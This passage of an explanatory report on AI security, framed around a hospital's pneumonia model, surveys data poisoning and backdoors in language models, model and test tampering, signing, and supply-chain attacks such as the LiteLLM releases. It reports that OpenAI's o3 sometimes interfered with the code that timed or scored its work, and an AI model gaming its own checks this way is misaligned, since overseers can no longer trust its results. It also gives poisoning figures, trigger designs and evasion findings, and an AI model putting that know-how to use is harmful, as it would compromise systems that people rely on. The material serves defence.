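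The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight set-ups in total. They tested each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and ran every combination three times.

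A poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The backdoor was supposed to make the model write normally without the phrase and produce gibberish after it. To measure this, the team used perplexity, which for a text of n tokens w₁ … wₙ is

exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the preceding tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50, so higher perplexity means the text is less predictable to the model. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

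The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack's success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make this work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. As with the marked X-rays, the reason may be that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned examples.

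An attacker could plausibly place far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical training collection. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

The experiment tested only simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated scheme for stealing data.

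Later training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded. They also ran a small imitation of safety training, in which poisoned models learned to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia, an open model. These results are encouraging for behaviour that developers already train against, such as helping with dangerous requests, but they are weaker evidence about behaviour that no developer has thought of. The team did not test realistic safety training.

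### A backdoor that survives later training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled.

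The team tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Rare characters | Ordinary file path |
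|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.1 | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0 | 51.9 |
| 4 billion | 10.5 | 92.7 |

Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts gives higher figures than the success rate per attempt. An agent that runs the harmful command in 1 per cent of attempts has a 27.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³²) of running it at least once in 32. The measure is reasonable for a tool that many people use all day, since a single success can compromise a machine.

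Clean training did not remove the backdoor. When the file path was the trigger, the largest model's figure was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of later training and 92.7 per cent after the last. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored as well as the clean one on general tests, with averages of 58.5 and 58.3 per cent.

At the 0.1 per cent poisoning rate, these attacks used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare-character trigger and the largest model, but the backdoor worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore comes from tests of one simple behaviour, measured before any later training, and is not a general threshold.

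### Why sabotage depends more on the share of poison

A saboteur doesn't have the advantage of an unused trigger, because clean data covers the same inputs as the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε grew. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

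Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C and a are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. A simple argument predicts that a should be 2. Training brings the model close to the bottom of a valley, where the error on clean data is lowest and the ground is flat. A little poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the error grows with the square of that distance. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage.

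The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but very influential examples. In a simplified mathematical model with limited data, they derived an exponent of q/(q + 2), where a smaller q means that extreme examples are more common. If q is 2, the exponent is one half, and cutting the poison to a tenth leaves about a third of the damage. The idea that language models behave this way for the same reason is a hypothesis. Whatever the reason, the damage shrinks as the share of poison falls.

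The share of poisoned examples can matter even when an attack has a specific target. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data meant to make the model Gemma-3 mention Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as potent as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which had the same 40 per cent share.

### False medical knowledge

Alber and colleagues replaced some of The Pile's text with medical misinformation and trained language models on the result. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the tokens made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. Their larger models trained on about 105 billion tokens, so that share would be about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 of the team's fake articles. The team had generated 50,000 articles for less than $100, so 1,700 would cost under $4. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

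This attack needed no trigger phrase. It sabotaged answers about particular medical subjects, and general exams were too broad to reveal it.

In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a 4-billion-parameter model worse at questions about fever by fine-tuning it on exam questions. When they only replaced right answers with wrong ones in 125 fever questions, the model's score on fever questions stayed at 79.8 per cent. They then used 125 questions in which a short, plausible explanation supported the wrong answer, mixed with 1,300 correct examples on other subjects. The fever score fell to 71.6 per cent, while the score on everything else fell from 82.1 to 78.9 per cent.

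Xie and colleagues conclude that the attack works only if the data contains no correct examples about fever, but their results are less clear-cut. With 400 correct fever examples in the data, the score was 75.4 per cent, still below the original 79.8. The test included only 183 fever questions, so the difference between 71.6 and 75.4 per cent is seven questions. Correct examples probably weaken the attack, but the experiment is too small to show how many would stop it.

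The share of poisoned examples mattered here too. When the team doubled the correct examples to 2,600 and kept the 125 poisoned ones, the fever score recovered to 78.7 per cent. With 250 poisoned examples, it fell again to 72.7 per cent. The model's earlier training and the clean data both contained a good deal about fever, but neither would contain anything about a meaningless trigger phrase.

Abtahi applies this kind of research to hospitals in eight hypothetical scenarios. In one, which is very close to the hospital group's project, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a set of one million, and a pneumonia model starts missing the disease in certain groups of patients. Abtahi's estimate that such an attack would go unnoticed for six to twelve months rests on judgement. Abtahi also cites laboratory studies in which a few hundred images were enough regardless of the size of the data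 set, but most of those studies used standard collections of everyday pictures. In a hospital, a few hundred images might well be enough if they carried an unusual mark, whereas the same number of wrong labels in a large patient group would be outnumbered by thousands of correct ones.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one X-ray in 100,000. The probability that a test set of 10,000 images contains at least one is

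1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent

Even if a test set of 10,000 images includes one with the trigger and the model gets it wrong, measured accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, random variation in which 10,000 images are chosen typically shifts the result by about 0.3 points, 30 times as much. The hospital would need about 300,000 test images for a 95 per cent chance of including a single trigger. If only the attacker ever uses the trigger, it won't appear in ordinary images, however many the hospital tests.

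Poison can also get into the test data. If the 250 altered X-rays enter the archive before the team sets aside 10,000 of the million images for testing, the test set will contain two or three of them on average. Those images have the attacker's labels, so a model with the backdoor scores higher on them than a clean model does. Having radiologists check the test labels by hand helps if they can't see the existing labels.

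Breaking down test results by patient group can expose a more common trigger. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test images show pneumonia, and 50 of those come from the patient group the attacker is targeting. The model normally finds 90 per cent of cases but misses all 50 of these. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.45 points, which is easy to overlook, but a table of results by group would show that the model found none of the 50. Abtahi's pneumonia attack is therefore easier to detect than it seems, provided the hospital reports that group separately.

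A single accuracy figure can mislead even without a rare trigger. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two language models to sort security alerts, using data that labelled malicious alerts from a user, Alice, as "benign". In the test, both poisoned models let through every malicious alert from Alice. Both scored 82.7 per cent on a general test, compared with about 18 per cent before fine-tuning, so a buyer could easily have taken them for a great improvement.

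The scores suggest that the poisoned models called every alert benign, rather than learning a backdoor aimed at Alice. About 85 per cent of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a program that called everything benign would have scored about as well. One of the untrained models scored 17.3 per cent, which adds up to 100 with the poisoned models' 82.7 per cent. That would happen if the untrained model had called every alert malicious and the poisoned ones had called every alert benign. Counting how many malicious alerts from other users the models caught would have shown whether this explanation was right, and would also have warned the buyer.

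### Filtering the data

Filters flag training examples that stand out, such as images with an identical mark or labels that conflict with those of similar images. Real data is full of oddities, so false alarms are common. A filter that caught 99 per cent of the 250 poisoned X-rays and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned images and 10,000 clean ones. If a radiologist paid $150 an hour spent two minutes on each, the review would cost about $50,000. Discarding all the flagged images would be cheaper, but many of the unusual ones will show rare diseases.

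An imperfect filter can stop a simple attack. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents were too few to work, so removing 60 per cent of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. But an attacker who expects such a filter can plant 625 documents and still have 250 left.

Poison can also be hard to tell from ordinary text. Hu and colleagues compared documents that demonstrated the harmful behaviour in sample conversations with documents that stated it as a fact in technical prose. The conversations would have been easier to filter out, but they were far less effective. With the file path as the trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded on 3.2 per cent of prompts using the conversations and 92.7 per cent using the prose.

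### Comparing models

A team can divide its data into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. An altered image can then influence only one model. With 1,001 models, 250 poisoned images can corrupt at most 250 votes, and the right answer still wins if at least 501 of the other 751 models are correct. This guarantee holds for any trigger, including one that nobody has discovered. However, the method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only about 1,000 of the hospital's million X-rays.

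Dividing the data by source requires far fewer models. In Abtahi's example, 50 institutions contribute 20,000 records each, and 250 of one institution's records are poisoned. These make up 0.025 per cent of the combined data but 1.25 per cent of that institution's share, so checking each institution's data separately is more likely to find them. If a separate model is trained on each institution's data, only one of the 50 models learns from the poisoned records. The method fails if the attacker can add records through many sources.

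Abtahi also proposes running models of different designs, suppliers and ages side by side, and investigating when the pattern of disagreement between them changes. Abtahi acknowledges that nobody has yet validated this for detecting poisoning. Models that learned from the same poisoned archive might agree on the wrong answer. A rare trigger would also produce very few disagreements compared with the 3 to 5 per cent of cases in which, according to Abtahi, radiologists disagree with each other.

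### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

Further training on clean data sometimes works against a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor's success fell to almost nothing. In Hu's experiment, however, a whole sequence of clean training left the backdoor in place. The amount of clean data seems to matter less than whether it contradicts the poisoned examples. A hospital could add the same corner mark to correctly labelled images and train on them, but it would have to find the backdoor first.

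Pruning means switching off parts of a network, here the parts that clean inputs rarely activate, because the backdoor may depend on them. Developers usually then train the model further to repair the side effects. According to Souly and colleagues, methods that rebuild a model by fine-tuning it on harmless examples can be ineffective for large models. Developers who don't have the trigger also can't directly confirm that pruning has removed the backdoor.

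Retraining from scratch is the surest remedy if the team knows which data to leave out. Retraining on the same files would recreate the backdoor. The team therefore needs a record of who supplied each image and when, so that it can exclude everything from a suspect account. Retraining is cheap for the hospital's classifier but could cost many millions for the largest language models.

Some safeguards can help even if the backdoor remains, because they don't depend on knowing the trigger. Alber and colleagues checked language models' medical statements against a database of known relations between diseases, drugs and symptoms. The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content, and its F1 score of 85.7 per cent implies that about one alarm in five was false. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and giving the agent few permissions. In the hospital, a radiologist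 can provide a similar safeguard by reading the X-ray before seeing the model's answer.

### When the attacker can still write to the data

A clean data set stays clean only if nobody can change it. Suppose the hospital team filters its million images on Monday and starts training on Friday. Anyone with write access to the storage can add 250 poisoned images on Wednesday, after the filter has run. An attacker who can also run the filter can revise the poisoned images until they pass.

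The team can record a checksum of every file at the end of the check and compare the files with that list when training begins. The list has to be stored where people who can change the images cannot edit it. An attacker who can edit the cleaning script can get around this, but that is tampering with code, not poisoning.

### How privacy rules can hinder detection

Finding poisoned data may require comparing records across patients, which privacy rules make harder. In one of Abtahi's scenarios, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Their false histories enter the medical records and later become training data for the hospital's models. Each visit looks genuine, so an investigator would have to look for patterns across many patients. Abtahi estimates the cost at $20,000 to $200,000 and rates confidence in this scenario as low.

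Such an investigation can be lawful under the GDPR and HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records. Abtahi finds that both allow hospitals to process data for legitimate operational and security purposes under certain conditions. But many institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules, so the practical obstacle is setting up and documenting a lawful procedure.

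The hospital group's own precautions could have a similar effect. If the team removes names and patient numbers before training, it can no longer notice that 250 of the "patients" have no appointments, prescriptions or earlier scans. Staff who are already allowed to see the archive can check for this before the images leave it. Deleting the training images afterwards protects patients, but if doctors later suspect a backdoor, investigators will have no images to examine. The hospital could keep a sealed copy for a fixed period, but it would then have another store of sensitive data to protect.

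### Poisoning outside experiments

The best-known real cases are cruder than the laboratory attacks. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that attackers had tried at least four times within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. This was poisoning through user feedback, and the attackers had an obvious financial motive. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after users steered it into posting racist messages. Some had told it to repeat their words, so only part of the episode resembles poisoning.

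Artists have also poisoned data in self-defence. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes small changes to pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong associations. People downloaded it about 250,000 times in its first five days. The downloads show that many people are willing to poison data, but not whether the poisoned pictures damaged any commercial model.

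None of these cases involved a hidden trigger. That is only weak evidence that attackers don't plant them, because a working backdoor passes the usual tests and its effects look like ordinary mistakes, whereas Gmail's attackers had to act on such a large scale that Google was almost certain to notice. The evidence is not enough to estimate how likely the hospital group is to face a backdoor, but it does show that attackers will poison data when it is profitable and easy. A fraudster trying to get past a bank's payment model has a much clearer motive than someone who wants a hospital to miss pneumonia.

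## Tampering with parameters, code and tests

Model tampering means changing a model's behaviour through its parameters, code or settings instead of its training data. An intruder could use it to make the hospital group's model miss marked X-rays without altering the training images. The methods OWASP lists include editing the stored parameters, adding layers and replacing the model.

Fewer people can tamper with a model than can poison its data, because tampering requires write access to the project's code, parameters or computers. In the hospital group, engineers, administrators and the cloud company have this access, and so does anyone who steals one of their logins. But a tamperer has more control than a poisoner, who has to get poisoned examples past any filters and hope the model learns what they intended.

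### From a changed file to a changed answer

Changing a single stored parameter can be enough. Suppose the classifier adds up the evidence in an image to a score s and converts it into a probability of pneumonia:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b))

Here b is one of the model's 25 million parameters. If s + b is 1.39, the probability is 80 per cent. If someone lowers b by 2, the probability for the same image falls to 35 per cent, and the doctor sees "no pneumonia". Ordinary tests would expose such a crude change, because the model would miss many cases. A backdoor is harder to notice. An attacker could plant one by training a copy of the model further on another machine and then replacing the original with it.

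Tampered training code can have the same effect as poisoned data. An attacker could add a line that puts a mark on some pneumonia images and relabels them as healthy when the program reads them. The files on disk stay the same, so comparing them with their recorded checksums would not reveal the tampering.

Changing the settings of a training run can ruin it or steer it. The learning rate η determines how far each training step moves the parameters. In a simple valley-shaped error curve with curvature c, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is 10, a rate of 0.05 halves the distance at every step. At 0.25 the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots the bottom and ends further from it than before, and training never settles. At 0.0005, 61 per cent of the distance remains after 100 steps, and the poor result could easily be mistaken for an experiment that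 didn't work well.

Data weights determine how much each example counts in training. Setting the weight of children's X-rays to zero removes them from training without deleting a file. An attacker could also increase the weight of images that were mislabelled by accident. With a weight of 100, 250 such images count as much as 25,000 images with a weight of 1.

Some language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a program called a reward function scores each answer and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the hospital trained its report-drafting model this way, someone could add a small penalty for recommending follow-up scans. The model would learn to recommend fewer, and a colleague might assume the penalty was meant to keep reports short. A change to the system prompt takes effect with the next request, without any training. OWASP recommends restricting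 access to reward functions and system prompts, keeping a history of their versions, and checking the current versions against the approved ones.

### Making a bad model look good

Tampering with a test doesn't change the model, but it can change which model the hospital releases. Suppose a model finds 600 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases in the test set, or 60 per cent. If someone removes 300 of the 400 missed images as "poor quality", the model finds 600 out of 700, or 86 per cent. Altering the scoring script to skip those images can have the same effect. Copying test images into the training set also raises the score, because the model is then trained on the answers.

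An engineer with a deadline has a motive to tamper, so the hospital has to consider its own staff as well as intruders. AI agents can tamper too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had sometimes interfered with the code that timed or scored its work. A team that lets agents write its training code should keep the scoring script where the agents can't edit it.

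### Why reading the parameters doesn't help

A reviewer can read a changed line of code but learns very little from comparing two parameter files. An hour of further training changes nearly all of the model's 25 million parameters, whether the purpose was to improve the model or to plant a backdoor. The reviewer has to rely on testing the model or on software that analyses the parameters, and both have limits.

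### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm can later sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that make the model approve the loan.

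Their first construction works with any classifier h and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The attacker treats most of the input as a message m and the rest, such as faint variations in some pixels, as a possible signature σ. The new classifier gives

- the attacker's answer, if σ is a valid signature of m
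- h(m, σ), otherwise.

An ordinary X-ray will practically never contain a valid signature, so the new classifier is as accurate as the old one. A tester who can only submit images would have to forge a signature to find an image on which the two differ. Seeing images that the attacker has already signed doesn't help the tester forge another signature, because each signature fits only its own message. The proof relies on the same assumption as most of cryptography, that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build such a model so that further training by the usual method leaves it unchanged. However, they don't try to hide the signature checker from someone who can examine the model's structure.

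Their second construction is hidden even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The program draws the numbers in gᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret k for which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts all the cosines by half a turn, which reverses their signs and flips the model's answer. Without k, telling these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a lattice problem, a type of problem hard enough that newer cryptography relies on it. But anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can easily copy the backdoor, because subtracting one from the other gives k.

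In this second case, the attacker runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who checks that the firm trained the model correctly also has to check where those numbers came from, or supply them.

This stronger result doesn't cover the hospital's classifier, which has many layers and adjusts all of them in training. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in a network's starting numbers can survive ordinary training. The theorems also don't imply that existing tests miss the backdoors attackers are likely to plant, or rule out defences that work without finding the backdoor. One such defence adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers, which works if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes.

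According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), label poisoning can't hide a backdoor this well. If a model can learn a rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker can't install it through labels either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. To get around this limit, an attacker needs something other than labels, such as control of the random numbers or the parameters, or training inputs designed around a secret key. The proof doesn't help the hospital much, because a defender who doesn't know there is a backdoor has no labelled triggers to learn from.

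### What detectors found in 2026

Detectors find many laboratory backdoors, especially those not designed to evade them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed the parameters of fine-tuned language models without running them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top-ranked candidate from the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger phrase. However, the models were small, and 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81 per cent. The method also failed on eight models trained with a penalty to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in their parameters.

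Results on larger models are mixed. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests detectors on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One method tries candidate phrases and ranks them by how often they cause the bad behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that search for the trigger mathematically never recovered it, and instead found other phrases that got past the models' safeguards. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports on TRACE, a method that compares how a model changed in training with known examples. TRACE reached an AUROC of 0.72 on trigger backdoors, and only when the known examples included backdoored ones.

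Another scanner lets the model write freely, because it may reproduce its poisoned training text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 texts was related to the backdoor.

All these tests were on language models. Khilar's method chooses from a fixed vocabulary, but a trigger in an X-ray can be any pattern of pixels, so the hospital couldn't simply apply the method to its classifier.

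### ByteDance and Grok

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern worked on an advertising technology team. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

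Social media posts claimed that the sabotage had disrupted more than 8,000 advanced chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures exaggerated. Fortune (2024) reported that the posts also described injected code and altered parameters.

ByteDance then sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. It alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because of a grievance over how resources were allocated, but the intern repeatedly denied involvement, according to TechNode (2024). Legal experts thought the sum matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing. If so, the damage was a small fraction of what the posts claimed. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), a Reuters story, describes the target as infrastructure for training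 a large language model, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement in October. No judgment appears to be public, so the intern's role remains an allegation.

In a later case, in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement in VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning and said that whoever made it had got round the company's code review. xAI reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and started to publish its prompts. This was tampering with a live system, and users soon noticed because the answers were so strange. A prompt that made Grok slightly favour one company's products could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

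### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to withstand deliberate forgery. An attacker can get past a simple checksum that only adds up a file's bytes by raising one byte and lowering another by the same amount. SHA-256, a widely used hash, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of those 256 bits. Nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

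The hash has to cover more than the parameters. OWASP points out that a model also needs settings, vocabulary files and code to run, and that a change to any of them can be malicious. If the hospital's software flags images with a probability above 50 per cent, raising that threshold to 90 in the settings file makes it miss many cases without changing the parameters or their hash.

An attacker who can replace both the model and its recorded hash will pass the check. A digital signature prevents this as long as the secret key is safe. The person who approves the model signs its hash with that key, and every hospital checks the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, and that June it published a specification. The tool lists the hashes of all the model's files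 and signs the list. OWASP's chapter still describes the specification as work in progress.

A valid signature shows that a model file hasn't changed since the team signed it, but not that the model was sound at the time. Suppose an intruder adds the relabelling line to the hospital's training code in March. The team trains the model on 3 April, gets a good test score, and signs the model on 10 April. On 20 April the hospitals check the signature, find it valid, and install a model with a backdoor. If a second intruder had swapped the file on 15 April, the same check would have detected the change.

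| What someone did | Hash check before installation | Code review | Repeating the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped the parameters after approval | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Edited the parameters before approval | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the repeat is exact |
| Added a harmful line to the training code | Misses it | Can detect it | Misses it, because the repeat uses the same line |
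| Chose the random numbers | Misses it | Might detect it | Detects it only if the hospital supplies the numbers |
| Removed hard cases from the test set | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The hospital can detect changes to the test set by recording a hash of it before anyone trains a model and comparing that with a new hash when the results come in.

Checking a stored file also doesn't protect the copy in a computer's memory. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium warned that attackers could change a running model through its host machine's firmware or operating system (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). The company did not report that this had happened.

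### Separate people for separate steps

OWASP recommends that different people write, review and release changes. Suppose each account has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. If one account can do all three jobs, the risk is 2 per cent. If the attacker needs three separate accounts and the risks are independent, it is 0.02³, or 0.0008 per cent. If one administrator can reset all three passwords, the risks are not independent, because the attacker needs only the administrator's account. Technical controls also have to enforce the rule. xAI had a review process for prompts, but someone changed Grok's prompt without going through it.

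A reviewer in the hospital can examine the training code, the settings and the record of where the data came from, but not the parameters. The review is therefore useful only if that code, those settings and that data produced the parameters.

### Repeating a training run

A second engineer can check this by running the approved code on the approved data on a separate machine, then comparing the hash of the result with that of the original. The hospital can afford to do this for every release at $30 a run, but fully repeating a training run that cost $100 million would be too expensive.

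Even an honest repeat rarely gives exactly the same parameters. Training uses random numbers to set the starting parameters and shuffle the images, so the second engineer has to use the same random numbers. Rounding is a harder problem. Computers store the numbers used in training with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000.

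The chips used for training add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition, which can slightly change the sum, can vary between runs, chip types and software versions. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so these tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps. If even one bit of the final parameters differs, their hash is completely different. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training and generally works only with the same type of chip and the same software.

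If repeating the training doesn't produce an identical model, the hospital can compare how the two models behave, but it couldn't distinguish a rarely triggered backdoor from the ordinary disagreements between two untampered runs.

Repeating only parts of the run takes less computation and leaves less time for rounding differences to grow. If the team saves 1,000 checkpoints, the second engineer can pick 50 at random, resume training from each, and check that the result matches the next saved checkpoint within a small tolerance. If someone tampered with 100 of the 1,000 steps between checkpoints, the engineer has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If they tampered with only one, the chance is 5 per cent. An attacker who knows the tolerance can also try to keep each change below it.

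## Data, models and software from outside suppliers

Most of what the hospital group uses to build its pneumonia model comes from other organisations. Like any software team, it uses an operating system, a training library and hundreds of smaller packages. It also uses some things an ordinary team rarely needs: a collection of labelled X-rays from another hospital, a classifier trained elsewhere on everyday photographs, and a published language model for drafting reports. A labelling firm supplies some of the labels, and a cloud company rents out the chips. The data, models, software and hosting that a developer gets from others make up its AI supply chain.

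Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured the software part. They chose 48 open-source projects that together cover the work of building and running an AI system, then counted the packages those projects need, directly or through other packages. They found 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the 48 projects themselves, other packages added nearly four more. If each package had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year (an invented figure) and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one malicious release would be 1 − 0.99999^11,508, or about 11 per cent. The hospital would need far fewer packages, but still too many for its team to read.

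Trained models add dependencies that no package manager checks. The hospital's add-on, trained on radiologists' reports, works properly only with the exact version of the language model it was trained with. If an engineer installs a newer version of the same size, the add-on may load without an error but produce worse drafts. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can make such a change without involving the customer. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a finding that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months. Customers who used whichever version was current would have received that change without asking for it.

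Suppliers' tools also run in the same environment as the training data, so a library that resizes images can open every X-ray that the engineer running it can open. Suppliers that store data on their own machines can lose it, as Fireworks did.

### The LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use AI models from many companies in the same way. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of the library on 24 March 2026. *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company that maintains the library, gives the fullest account of how this happened.

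LiteLLM's developers used an automated process to test their code, scan it for security flaws and publish new versions. The scan used Trivy, another open-source tool. The developers had not specified which version of Trivy to use, and the process ran one that attackers had tampered with. Every step ran in a shared environment that also held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so Trivy could read them even though it did not need them.

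With the stolen credentials, the attackers could bypass LiteLLM's release process and upload files directly to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The malicious code searched a computer for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the second version ran whenever any Python program started. On an affected machine in the hospital, starting a training script would have been enough to run the malicious code.

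PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. The Next Web puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month, which averages about 90,000 every 40 minutes, though many of those would have been older versions. Some victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically. Removing the package was not enough, since the attackers might already have the victims' credentials. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

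The Next Web dates the releases to 27 March, as does a lawsuit it describes. The maintainers' date is more reliable, and the difference matters because a team that checked its installation logs only for 27 March would have found nothing.

The attack did not affect people who used LiteLLM's official container, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM's developers had already fixed the version of each package, so building the container did not bring in the malicious releases. Fixing Trivy to a clean version would also have helped.

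Dholakia and Jaff have since changed how LiteLLM publishes software. They are moving tests, scans and publishing into separate environments, and replacing long-lived credentials with short-lived ones. LiteLLM now signs its containers, and they also plan to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. The company describes its account of the Trivy connection only as its current understanding, but the explanation fits the evidence it has published.

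### Mercor

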